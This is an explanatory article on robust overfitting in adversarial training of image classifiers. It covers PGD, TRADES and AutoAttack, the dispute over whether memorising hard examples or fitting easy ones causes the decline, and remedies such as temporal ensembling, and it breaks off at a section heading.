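# Robust overfitting in adversarial training: memorisation, loss distributions and the dispute over the cause

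## Adversarial training and the fall in robust accuracy

Robust overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the usual method of making an image classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. Past a certain point in training, the classifier keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named the effect and documented it on four image datasets. Researchers agree that it happens but disagree about why, and about which training images cause it.

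An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For images, the limit is usually a cap on how far any single pixel value may move (an ℓ∞ limit), though some experiments cap the Euclidean length of the whole change instead (an ℓ2 limit). The size of the cap is the perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary training gives very little protection against such attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, and a simple one-step attack cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

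### The objective and the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for a training image, yᵢ for its label, δᵢ for the change to the image and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds, for each image, the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Because this changes the weights, the old adversarial examples are out of date, and the next pass needs new ones.

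Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it as follows.

1. Start from a random change δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, and its size plays no part.
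4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to the edge, then return to step 2.

Each step of PGD updates the perturbation by δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε). Suppose the budget ε is 8 and the step size α is 2. If a pixel's perturbation is +7 and the gradient's sign is positive, the step would take it to +9, so clipping returns it to +8. If the sign is negative, it becomes +5. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps when training on CIFAR-10, enough to move a perturbation 14 units within an allowed range of 16. To check that the approximation was decent, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers.

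The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under PGD-20, the same attack with 20 steps. An ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because an attack of N steps needs roughly N times the gradient computations of ordinary training.

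This direct recipe, which fits the true labels on attacked images, is called PGD-AT. The main alternative is TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has two terms. The first fits the true labels on clean images. The second, which doesn't use the labels, penalises the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. The inner attack perturbs the image to make that difference as large as possible. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between the two terms. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a small network, raising the weight from 1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

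### Reading a loss as a probability

The dispute over robust overfitting turns on which training examples have small losses and which have large ones, so it helps to know what the numbers mean. The loss is almost always cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Turned round:

true-class probability = e^(−loss)

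A loss of 0.2 means that the network gives the true class a probability of about 82%. The probability is about 61% at a loss of 0.5, 22% at 1.5, and 1.8% at 4.0. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30 with 10 classes and 4.61 with 100.

When the loss on an example is below 0.69, the network assigns the true class more than half the probability, so its answer must be right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 means the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class has more and the answer must be wrong. Between those values the answer can be either, so "small-loss" and "large-loss" are not synonyms for "right" and "wrong". What counts as a high loss also depends on the number of classes. A loss of 3 is worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 but better than guessing on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

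### PGD and AutoAttack as tests

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack overestimates it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why PGD overestimates robust accuracy. The first is its fixed step size, which is rarely the best choice. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When the true-class probability is very close to 1, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

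Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. The drops were fairly small for the standard methods. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network went from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, a TRADES network from 56.4% to 53.1%, and a network from Rice and colleagues from 58% to 53.4%. Most of the figures below rest on PGD alone, so they are probably a few points too high.

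### What happened when training went on

Rice and colleagues ran the PGD-AT recipe to the end and plotted the error on test images throughout. Their main CIFAR-10 run lasted 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy, the accuracy on test images under attack, peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It then fell, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, while robust accuracy on the training images continued to rise. The best–last gap was 8.2 points.

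The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes):

| Dataset | Limit | Robust test error, best (%) | Robust test error, end (%) | Gap (points) | Clean test error, best → end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
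| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

("Best" means the checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, with the lowest robust test error. The clean error in the last column comes from that same checkpoint.)

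The ImageNet rows show the largest gaps, but their evidence is the messiest, so the CIFAR rows are a better basis for conclusions. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training released models instead of starting from scratch, the curves were noisy, and the final ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of almost 9 points.

TRADES overfits too. Its developers reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear improvement over PGD-AT, but their published code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose from a best of 45.0% to 50.6%. They then stopped PGD-AT early too, using the same network architecture and the attack from the TRADES code, and it reached a robust error of 42.3%. This suggests that much of the apparent progress in training methods came from early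 stopping.

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 starts right after a sudden cut in the learning rate, but it also occurs with gentler schedules. Rice and colleagues tried four: many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine curve, and a cycle that rises and then falls. With all four, robust error still rose after its low point, though more smoothly, and the best checkpoint was worse than with the sudden cut. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding robust overfitting, since its best checkpoint fell near the end of training, but stretching it over 300 epochs gave worse results both at the best checkpoint and at the end. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also reports severe robust overfitting after epoch 130 with cosine and linear schedules.

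Changing the network's size doesn't remove the effect either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-10 network and found a gap between best and final error at every width. Wider networks still had lower error at both points. Doubling the usual width reduced the best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Error therefore fell with a larger network but rose with longer training, although both let the network fit the training data more closely.

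They also tested standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise large weights, cutout blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They compared these methods with early stopping, which sets aside 1,000 training images, tracks the robust error on them, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest error.

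| Method (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Robust test error, best (%) | Robust test error, end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 |

At the end of training, none of the cures beat early stopping. Strong doses of weight regularisation did stop the overfitting, but they weakened the network so much that it ended up worse off anyway. Combining a cure with early stopping brought little, with one exception: extra data plus early stopping reached 40.2%. (The large gap in that row comes mostly from test error that jumped around by almost ten points from epoch to epoch, and much less from a steady decline.)

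Part of that 2020 finding has not lasted. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reported that more varied augmentation steadily reduced robust overfitting and also improved the best accuracy. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined augmentation with averaging the network's weights over the course of training, and reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data. Adversarial training can now achieve higher robust accuracy than early stopping alone allows, but the decline in plain adversarial training remains and still needs explaining.

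### Two things it is easily confused with

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy as adversarial training continues. It is distinct from the gap between training and test accuracy, which almost every trained network has and which is wide in adversarially trained networks. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD-AT and TRADES both reach almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. If a network scores 99% on training images and 55% on test images, and further training leaves the 55% unchanged, the gap is large but the extra training has done no harm. This is roughly the situation in ordinary deep learning, where people train for as long as they can because test error usually keeps improving.

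Catastrophic overfitting has a different mechanism from robust overfitting, despite the similar name. It occurs in adversarial training that saves computation by using a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that such training could match PGD-AT if each attack began from a random point, but collapsed with the wrong settings. Starting every attack from the clean image gave a network with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% against PGD. A random start raised accuracy against PGD to 44.0%, but setting the step size to twice the perturbation budget returned it to zero. The collapse is abrupt. In one run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the network fitted the weak FGSM attack around epoch 13, and its accuracy against FGSM rose while its accuracy against PGD fell, on both training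 and test images.

A stronger attack on the training images is therefore enough to reveal catastrophic overfitting, but not robust overfitting, which appears only on new images, even under the attack used in training. When Rice and colleagues used a smaller step size in FGSM training, they avoided catastrophic overfitting, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) nevertheless proposes a single framework for both problems and for ordinary overfitting.

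### What an explanation has to fit

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting begins after the first learning-rate cut. In Wei, Guo and Wang's *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, the best checkpoint came at epoch 108 of 200. On SVHN, however, robust error began to rise before any cut. Rice and colleagues had started those runs at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate the CIFAR-10 runs reach after their first cut, and they suggest that this was already below the level at which overfitting begins. If so, the low rate matters, and the cut is just the usual way of reaching it. In Mądry and colleagues' training curves, the adversarial loss on the CIFAR-10 training images drops sharply at each cut, which hints at the effect of a low rate.

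Robust overfitting also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 10 (in units of 1/255) and tested each network at its own budget. They saw no robust overfitting with small budgets, but it dominated with large ones. Wei and colleagues still found an effect at 2/255, though it was weaker. Explanations that appeal only to network size, dataset size or length of training cannot easily account for this pattern, because none of those changes with ε.

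Clean accuracy often improves while robust accuracy falls. In the CIFAR-10 run above, clean error went from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same epochs in which robust error rose by 8.2 points. Early stopping therefore gives up some accuracy on clean images, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), test images that lose their robustness between the best and the last checkpoint are still classified correctly when they are not attacked. However, clean error rose on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 limit.

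Robust overfitting appears on four datasets, under two kinds of limit on the perturbation and with three training methods, so a quirk of CIFAR-10 can't explain it. An explanation should also account for the rare exceptions, such as a small network that Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES on that method's original short schedule, which showed no decline.

There are two main explanations for robust overfitting. One, which grew out of *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, is that networks memorise the labels of hard examples, which have a large adversarial loss, and that this does not help them classify new images. Yu and colleagues argue instead that robustness falls because networks keep fitting examples whose loss is already small, even under attack.

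## The case that networks memorise labels on hard examples

Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed the memorisation account in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They argue that some training images, once attacked, are too ambiguous for a confident answer, but that a network trained for long enough memorises a confident answer for them anyway. They first asked whether an adversarially trained network can memorise at all, and then whether memorisation does harm.

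### Training on random labels

Ordinary training can fit images with random labels. These labels follow no pattern, so the network has to memorise each one separately. Adversarial training makes this harder because the network must give the same arbitrary label to every version of an image within the perturbation budget. The boundary between classes then has to curve around individual images while staying outside the perturbation budget of each.

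To test whether a network can memorise labels during adversarial training, Dong, Xu and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label drawn at random from the ten classes. They trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, with PGD-AT and with TRADES, using ten-step PGD attacks at a budget of 8/255. Both methods fit true labels almost perfectly, but on random labels PGD-AT failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.55% robust accuracy on the training images. On test images, the TRADES network scored 9.79% without an attack, about what guessing gives, and 0.15% under attack.

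The same difference between the methods appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other network designs and under an ℓ2 limit, though TRADES did not reach 100% training accuracy on SVHN. TRADES could still fit random labels at a budget of 16/255. At 32/255 neither method got near 100%, but they couldn't fit the true labels at that budget either.

Dong, Xu and colleagues also report that the usual regularisers don't significantly affect the ability to memorise random labels, though their figures show a drop. Random crops and flips lowered TRADES's robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 86.10%, and adding weight decay (ℓ2 regularisation) lowered it to 69.62%. With true labels, the same combination reached 97.28%. Adversarial training normally uses these regularisers, so 69.62% is the more relevant figure for robust overfitting. It is still far above the 10% or so that a network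 could reach without memorising.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters a network needs to fit any labels on N points while giving the same answer everywhere within a set radius of each point. The number depends on the ratio of that radius to half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. When the ratio is tiny, about √N parameters are enough, the same as for memorising without robustness, and the number rises as the ratio grows. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a ratio of one half, some datasets can't be fitted this way unless the network's first layer has at least 768 units. These results concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them, and the failure of PGD-AT is a case where training doesn't find them.

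### Why PGD-AT fails where TRADES succeeds

Lack of capacity can't explain why PGD-AT failed, since TRADES succeeded with the same network. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried larger networks, a one-step attack, other optimisers and other learning rates, but PGD-AT still failed. Only a smaller perturbation budget helped, with PGD-AT converging at 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above.

They attribute the difference to the order in which the network learns. The clean-image term in the TRADES loss dominates early in training. Over the first 25 epochs, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust training accuracy did not, so the network was memorising the labels of clean images before it learned to give the same labels to attacked ones. PGD-AT, which has no such term, has to fit attacked images from the start, and its gradients are erratic.

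A theorem shows where the erratic behaviour can come from. Write L for the loss on a clean image, J for the loss on the same image after the attack, and θ₁ and θ₂ for two settings of the network's weights. All gradients are with respect to the weights. Assume that moving the image by a distance r changes the gradient of L by at most K·r. Then:

‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

The bound follows because the attack moves the image by at most ε at either setting of the weights, so the attacked gradient differs from the clean one by at most εK. Comparing two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, counts that difference once for each, which adds up to 2εK. When θ₁ and θ₂ are very close, the clean gradients are nearly equal, but the 2εK term remains. A tiny change in the weights can therefore barely change the clean gradient but greatly change the attacked one, because the attack may produce a different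 perturbation.

An upper bound only shows that such swings are possible. TRADES has a similar bound with a different constant, so the theorem alone can't explain why PGD-AT fails and TRADES doesn't. The measurements are stronger evidence. When Dong, Xu and colleagues moved the weights of an untrained network slightly in a random direction, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly and the TRADES gradient changed more smoothly. The PGD-AT gradients on the same images also varied more in direction from one epoch to the next.

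They then tested the explanation by changing the PGD-AT loss to

(1 − γ) · clean loss + γ · adversarial loss

and raising γ gradually from 0 to 1. Training starts on clean images and ends on the plain PGD-AT objective. With this change, the network fitted the random labels. This is good evidence that the trouble lay in the early stage of training, and that the PGD-AT objective itself is compatible with memorising random labels.

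### From random labels to true ones

These experiments prove that a network can memorise attacked images, but not that it does so when the labels are true, or that memorising lowers robust test accuracy. The ability to fit random labels is also a poor predictor of robust overfitting. When Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on true CIFAR-10 labels, robust test accuracy fell from the best checkpoint to the last by an average of 7.71 points over three runs with PGD-AT, which can't fit random labels at 8/255 without help, and by 2.77 points with TRADES, which can.

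Their runs with partly random labels are more relevant. Test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the wrong labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. In adversarial training, as in ordinary training, networks seem to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. The hypothesis about robust overfitting is, in effect, that a dataset with correct labels behaves as if some of them were wrong.

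1. Some training images lie close to the boundary between two classes.
2. The attacker may move each image anywhere within the perturbation budget. For an image near the boundary, the worst version in that range is ambiguous, so the right response to it is a prediction with low confidence.
3. The one-hot label sets the target for that worst version at probability 1 for the true class, just as it does for an easy image.
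4. Early in training, the network fits the easier images and leaves the hard ones with a high adversarial loss.
5. After the learning-rate cut, the network fits the hard ones too. Since their targets are unsuitable, it can only do so by memorising, and robust test accuracy falls.

Suppose the correct prediction for the worst-case version of a cat photograph is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog". A network that predicts this has a loss of 0.51 against the one-hot label. Training continues past this point because the loss can still fall. Predicting 95% "cat" lowers it to 0.05, but that prediction is much too confident.

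Dong, Xu and colleagues call such labels noisy because a correct label for the clean photograph can still be a bad target for its attacked version. They specify that they don't mean the dataset's labels are wrong. (They blur this distinction a little in an appendix, where they remark that the images with the highest adversarial loss are hard to recognise and may have wrong labels.) Other researchers later turned the idea into a formal argument about label noise.

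The comparison between PGD-AT and TRADES fits this hypothesis better than it fits a simple explanation based on capacity. Only PGD-AT applies the one-hot label directly to the attacked image. The TRADES penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one, which is a softer target when the clean prediction spreads probability over several classes. One would therefore expect a smaller best–last gap for TRADES, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

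### The evidence for the hypothesis

One piece of evidence from Dong, Xu and colleagues is that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets such as 1/255, with both PGD-AT and TRADES. If the attacker can barely change an image, the adversarial example is about as clear as the original, so the one-hot label still fits. A larger budget lets the attacker push more images to a boundary between classes.

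Separately trained networks largely match in which images are hard for them. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random seeds and ranked all the training images by adversarial loss under each. Kendall's rank coefficient, the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.85. Ignoring ties, this means that the rankings matched on 92.5% of pairs. Between two different architectures, a wide residual network and the smaller ResNet-18, the coefficient was 0.78, or a match on 89% of pairs. Whether an image is hard therefore depends mostly on the image rather than on the particular training run.

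Both pieces of evidence are correlational. Changing the budget ε is an intervention, but it changes much besides the suitability of the labels, including how far the training loss can fall and which features survive the attack. Any account in which large perturbations cause robust overfitting predicts the same pattern. Yu and colleagues, who hold the rival view, also observe it but interpret it differently. The agreement between networks is even weaker support. It doesn't show that the hard images have unsuitable labels, or that fitting them lowers test accuracy. Networks that agree on which images are hard also agree on which are easy, so the coefficient would be just as high if the easy images caused the overfitting.

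In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether networks memorise hard images. They picked out the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that a network had most often got wrong during training, then trained one network on the full training set and another on everything except these images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 images was as high as 100% for the first network and 0% for the second. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. The selection partly explains this contrast, since a network would be expected to miss the images it keeps getting wrong if it can't train on them. Even so, the result shows that adversarial training fits these hard images by memorising them.

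In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result on CIFAR-100. They gave each training image a memorisation value, defined as the probability that a network classifies the image correctly when it is in the training set minus the probability when it isn't. They called images with a value above 0.15 atypical, which covered about 40% of the training set. Adversarial training fitted nearly all of these atypical images. On test images that resemble them, clean accuracy rose towards 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at around 10% throughout training.

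That flat line is a problem for the memorisation account, because accuracy that never rose above 10% has little room to fall. For the account to hold, memorising hard images must mainly reduce accuracy on easier test images. Xu, Liu and colleagues did find lower robust accuracy on typical test images when the training set included atypical ones, which is consistent with this.

The hypothesis also has to explain why accuracy on clean images often improves during robust overfitting. In the PGD-AT run that Dong, Xu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, it rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) emphasises this combination of robust overfitting and good clean accuracy, and describes it as an absence of "clean memorization". If the network were simply memorising bad labels, its clean accuracy should fall too. One reply is that,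 under the hypothesis, the labels are bad only for attacked images, but Dong, Xu and colleagues don't work out how the harm stays confined to those images.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* states in its abstract that memorisation "could result in robust overfitting", but names it as the cause in its later analysis. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of research on memorisation, repeats the weaker wording. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim.

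### Temporal ensembling

If the network goes wrong by becoming too confident about hard images, a penalty on overconfidence should help. Dong, Xu and colleagues borrowed one called temporal ensembling from research on noisy labels and on training with few labels. For each training image, the method keeps a running average p of the network's predictions on the clean version and updates it every epoch:

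p ← 0.9 · p + 0.1 · f(x)

Here f(x) is the network's current prediction, a list of class probabilities. The training loss for an attacked image x′ then becomes

L(f(x′), y) + w · ‖f(x′) − p̂‖²

where L is the usual cross-entropy against the label y, p̂ is the average rescaled so that its entries sum to 1, and w is a weight that rises gradually to 30. The attack maximises the whole expression.

The average changes slowly, and after ten epochs the older predictions still make up 35% of it. When the learning rate drops and the network begins to fit hard images, the average still reflects the lower confidence of earlier epochs, so the penalty counteracts the change. In the cat photograph example, with an average of 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", moving the attacked prediction from that average to 95% for "cat" would lower the cross-entropy by 0.46 but, at full weight, raise the penalty from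 zero to 7.35. For an easy image, the average is already close to the one-hot label, so the penalty has little effect.

Dong, Xu and colleagues compared the method with four others, all added to PGD-AT. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the other classes. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's averaged predictions into the labels. A third method combines weight averaging with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side. Each selects examples with a small loss for the other to train on, because a small loss suggests that the label is correct.

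| Method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ∞, 8/255) | PGD-10, best → final (%) | Gap (points) | AutoAttack, best → final (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT alone | 52.64 → 44.92 | 7.72 | 47.74 → 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 53.70 → 48.90 | 4.80 | 49.02 → 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.81 → 53.31 | 0.50 | 50.21 → 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 54.89 → 53.80 | 1.09 | 50.42 → 49.83 | 0.59 |
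| Co-teaching | 51.27 → 50.52 | 0.75 | 49.60 → 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79 → 54.83 | 0.96 | 50.59 → 49.62 | 0.97 |

(Dong, Xu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test set itself, which flatters the best figures slightly.)

Temporal ensembling removed most of the fall in robust accuracy and raised the final network's robust accuracy by almost ten points under PGD-10 and nearly eight under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy at the end of training was about two points lower. The penalty also worked with TRADES, where the average PGD-10 gap over three runs shrank from 2.77 points to 0.89. On SVHN, the PGD-AT gap shrank from 7.54 points to 0.69. More of the gap remained with a larger network on CIFAR-10, where it shrank from 6.31 points to 2.67.

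Dong, Xu and colleagues conclude that their temporal ensembling method is more robust than the alternatives. It is under PGD-10, but self-adaptive training and the combination of distillation and weight averaging both score higher under AutoAttack, by margins too small to be meaningful. Lee and colleagues later reran the comparison with a wide residual network and a different strong attack. Temporal ensembling raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 52.84%, while distillation with weight averaging reached 53.49%.

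The penalty's success is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the penalty could improve robustness even if no label were noisy. It compares the prediction on the attacked image with an average of predictions on the clean one, so it also trains the network to make the same prediction with and without an attack, much as TRADES does. The penalty also raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD-10 by about three points, which suggests that it does more than prevent a decline late in training.

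Co-teaching is in some ways the more informative row of the table. Dong, Xu and colleagues reject leaving out hard images that may have bad labels on practical grounds, because adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training and discarding examples loses robustness that a penalty can keep. Co-teaching cut the PGD-10 gap from 7.72 points to 0.75, though it ended 4.3 points below temporal ensembling under PGD-10 and 1.1 points below it under AutoAttack. Of all the experiments in the paper, it comes closest to acting on the suspect examples themselves. It is still an indirect test, because training two networks on each other's selections changes more than the choice of data. Training on chosen subsets of the images is a cleaner test.

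### The same diagnosis for language models

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the memorisation account to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, two language models already trained on large amounts of text, to classify film-review sentences by sentiment and news stories by topic. The adversarial training perturbed the vectors that represent the words. With three training methods, BERT's adversarial loss on the sentiment training set fell close to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on test sentences kept rising.

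Zhu and Rao checked for memorisation by attacking the training sentences again from new random starting points. With two of the three methods, the loss stayed small and accuracy high. They concluded that the model had memorised its adversarial training data. The test shows that the models fit their training sentences robustly, but a model that generalised would pass it too. When the new attack took more than the ten steps used in training, accuracy on the training sentences fell sharply. This suggests the models had partly adapted to the strength of the training attack, which is a different failure from the one seen in images.

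Dropout and weight decay didn't solve the problem. Zhu and Rao had more success with flooding, which replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b for a small constant b, usually 0.1. Once J drops below b, the gradient changes sign and training pushes J back up, so J can't settle at zero. With flooding, the adversarial test loss stopped rising. Results against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, were mixed. In single runs on the sentiment data, flooding raised robust accuracy from 8.94% to 11.93% with one training method and lowered it from 14.56% to 11.24% with another.

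Flooding is an odd remedy for a problem with hard examples, because it takes effect only when the loss is already small. Zhu and Rao say its purpose is to make the model less confident about some small-loss data, which is the kind of data Yu and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

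## What training on easy and hard examples shows

If memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, a network that never trains on those images should not overfit. Several groups have tested this by ranking the training images by difficulty and training on only some of them.

### Ranking images by difficulty

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, averaged the adversarial loss of each training image over every epoch of a run. They then turned the averages into a rank between 0 and 1:

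d(x) = share of training images with a lower average loss + ½ · share with the same average loss

An image with d = 0.9 had a higher average loss than about 90% of the training set. The first version, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), uses the opposite scale, with the hardest images near 0.

Because the average covers the whole run, an image can rank as hard and still have a small loss by the end of training. Yu and colleagues instead sort examples by their loss at a given moment.

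As in the memorisation paper, the ranking of images by difficulty hardly depends on the network. When Liu and colleagues changed the architecture or the length of training, an image's rank moved by less than 0.04 on average. It moved by 0.17 when they switched from PGD examples to clean images, so the images that are hard under attack differ somewhat from those that are hard in ordinary training.

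### Training on 10,000 images

Liu and colleagues next trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, at a budget of 8/255, and tested them on the whole test set. One network trained on the easiest 1,000 images of each class, one on the hardest 1,000, and one on a random selection. Robust test error rose late in training, as usual, for the network trained on random images, but not for the one trained on the easiest images. The network trained on the hardest images had robust test accuracy close to guessing throughout, and training for longer or using other optimisers and learning rates did not help.

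The pattern was the same on SVHN with subsets of 20,000. It weakened as the perturbation budget shrank, and in ordinary training even the hardest images produced a usable network. Lee and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison on CIFAR-10:

| 10,000 training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, robust accuracy (%) |
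|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| Hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

In ordinary training, the two subsets are almost equally useful (first column), so most of the hardest images must have sensible labels, even though adversarial training fails on them.

Liu and colleagues describe the result on the hardest images as more severe overfitting, but this uses the term loosely, because accuracy that never rises above guessing cannot decline later. The network trained on the easiest images is better evidence, because it still learns something without the late decline in accuracy.

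### Following easy and hard images through one run

Real training sets mix easy and hard images, so Liu and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10, divided the images into ten equal groups by difficulty and plotted the average loss of four of them. The loss of the easiest group fell fastest early in training, while the loss of the harder groups fell fastest late in training, as robust test error rose. The activations in the network's last hidden layer, which Liu and colleagues treat as a measure of robust features, also grew first for easy images and later for hard ones.

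This match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because it arises partly from hard images having more loss left to reduce. Loss cannot go below zero, so it can fall ten times as far from 2.0 as from 0.2. In any run that keeps fitting the data, the hard groups would therefore show the steepest fall late in training, whether or not fitting them causes robust overfitting.

Lee and colleagues make a similar argument using accuracy. In their run, training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same after the learning-rate cut, while robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest rose and test accuracy fell. They conclude that the hard images are mostly responsible. But accuracy on easy images can stay level even if the network is still becoming more confident about them, which is the behaviour Yu and colleagues blame.

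Lee and colleagues also tested the timing more directly, by training on all the images for 100 epochs and then dropping the hard ones. Robust test accuracy ended higher than when they kept training on everything. Ordinary training gained from the same change, but by less.

### A model in which hard data do harm

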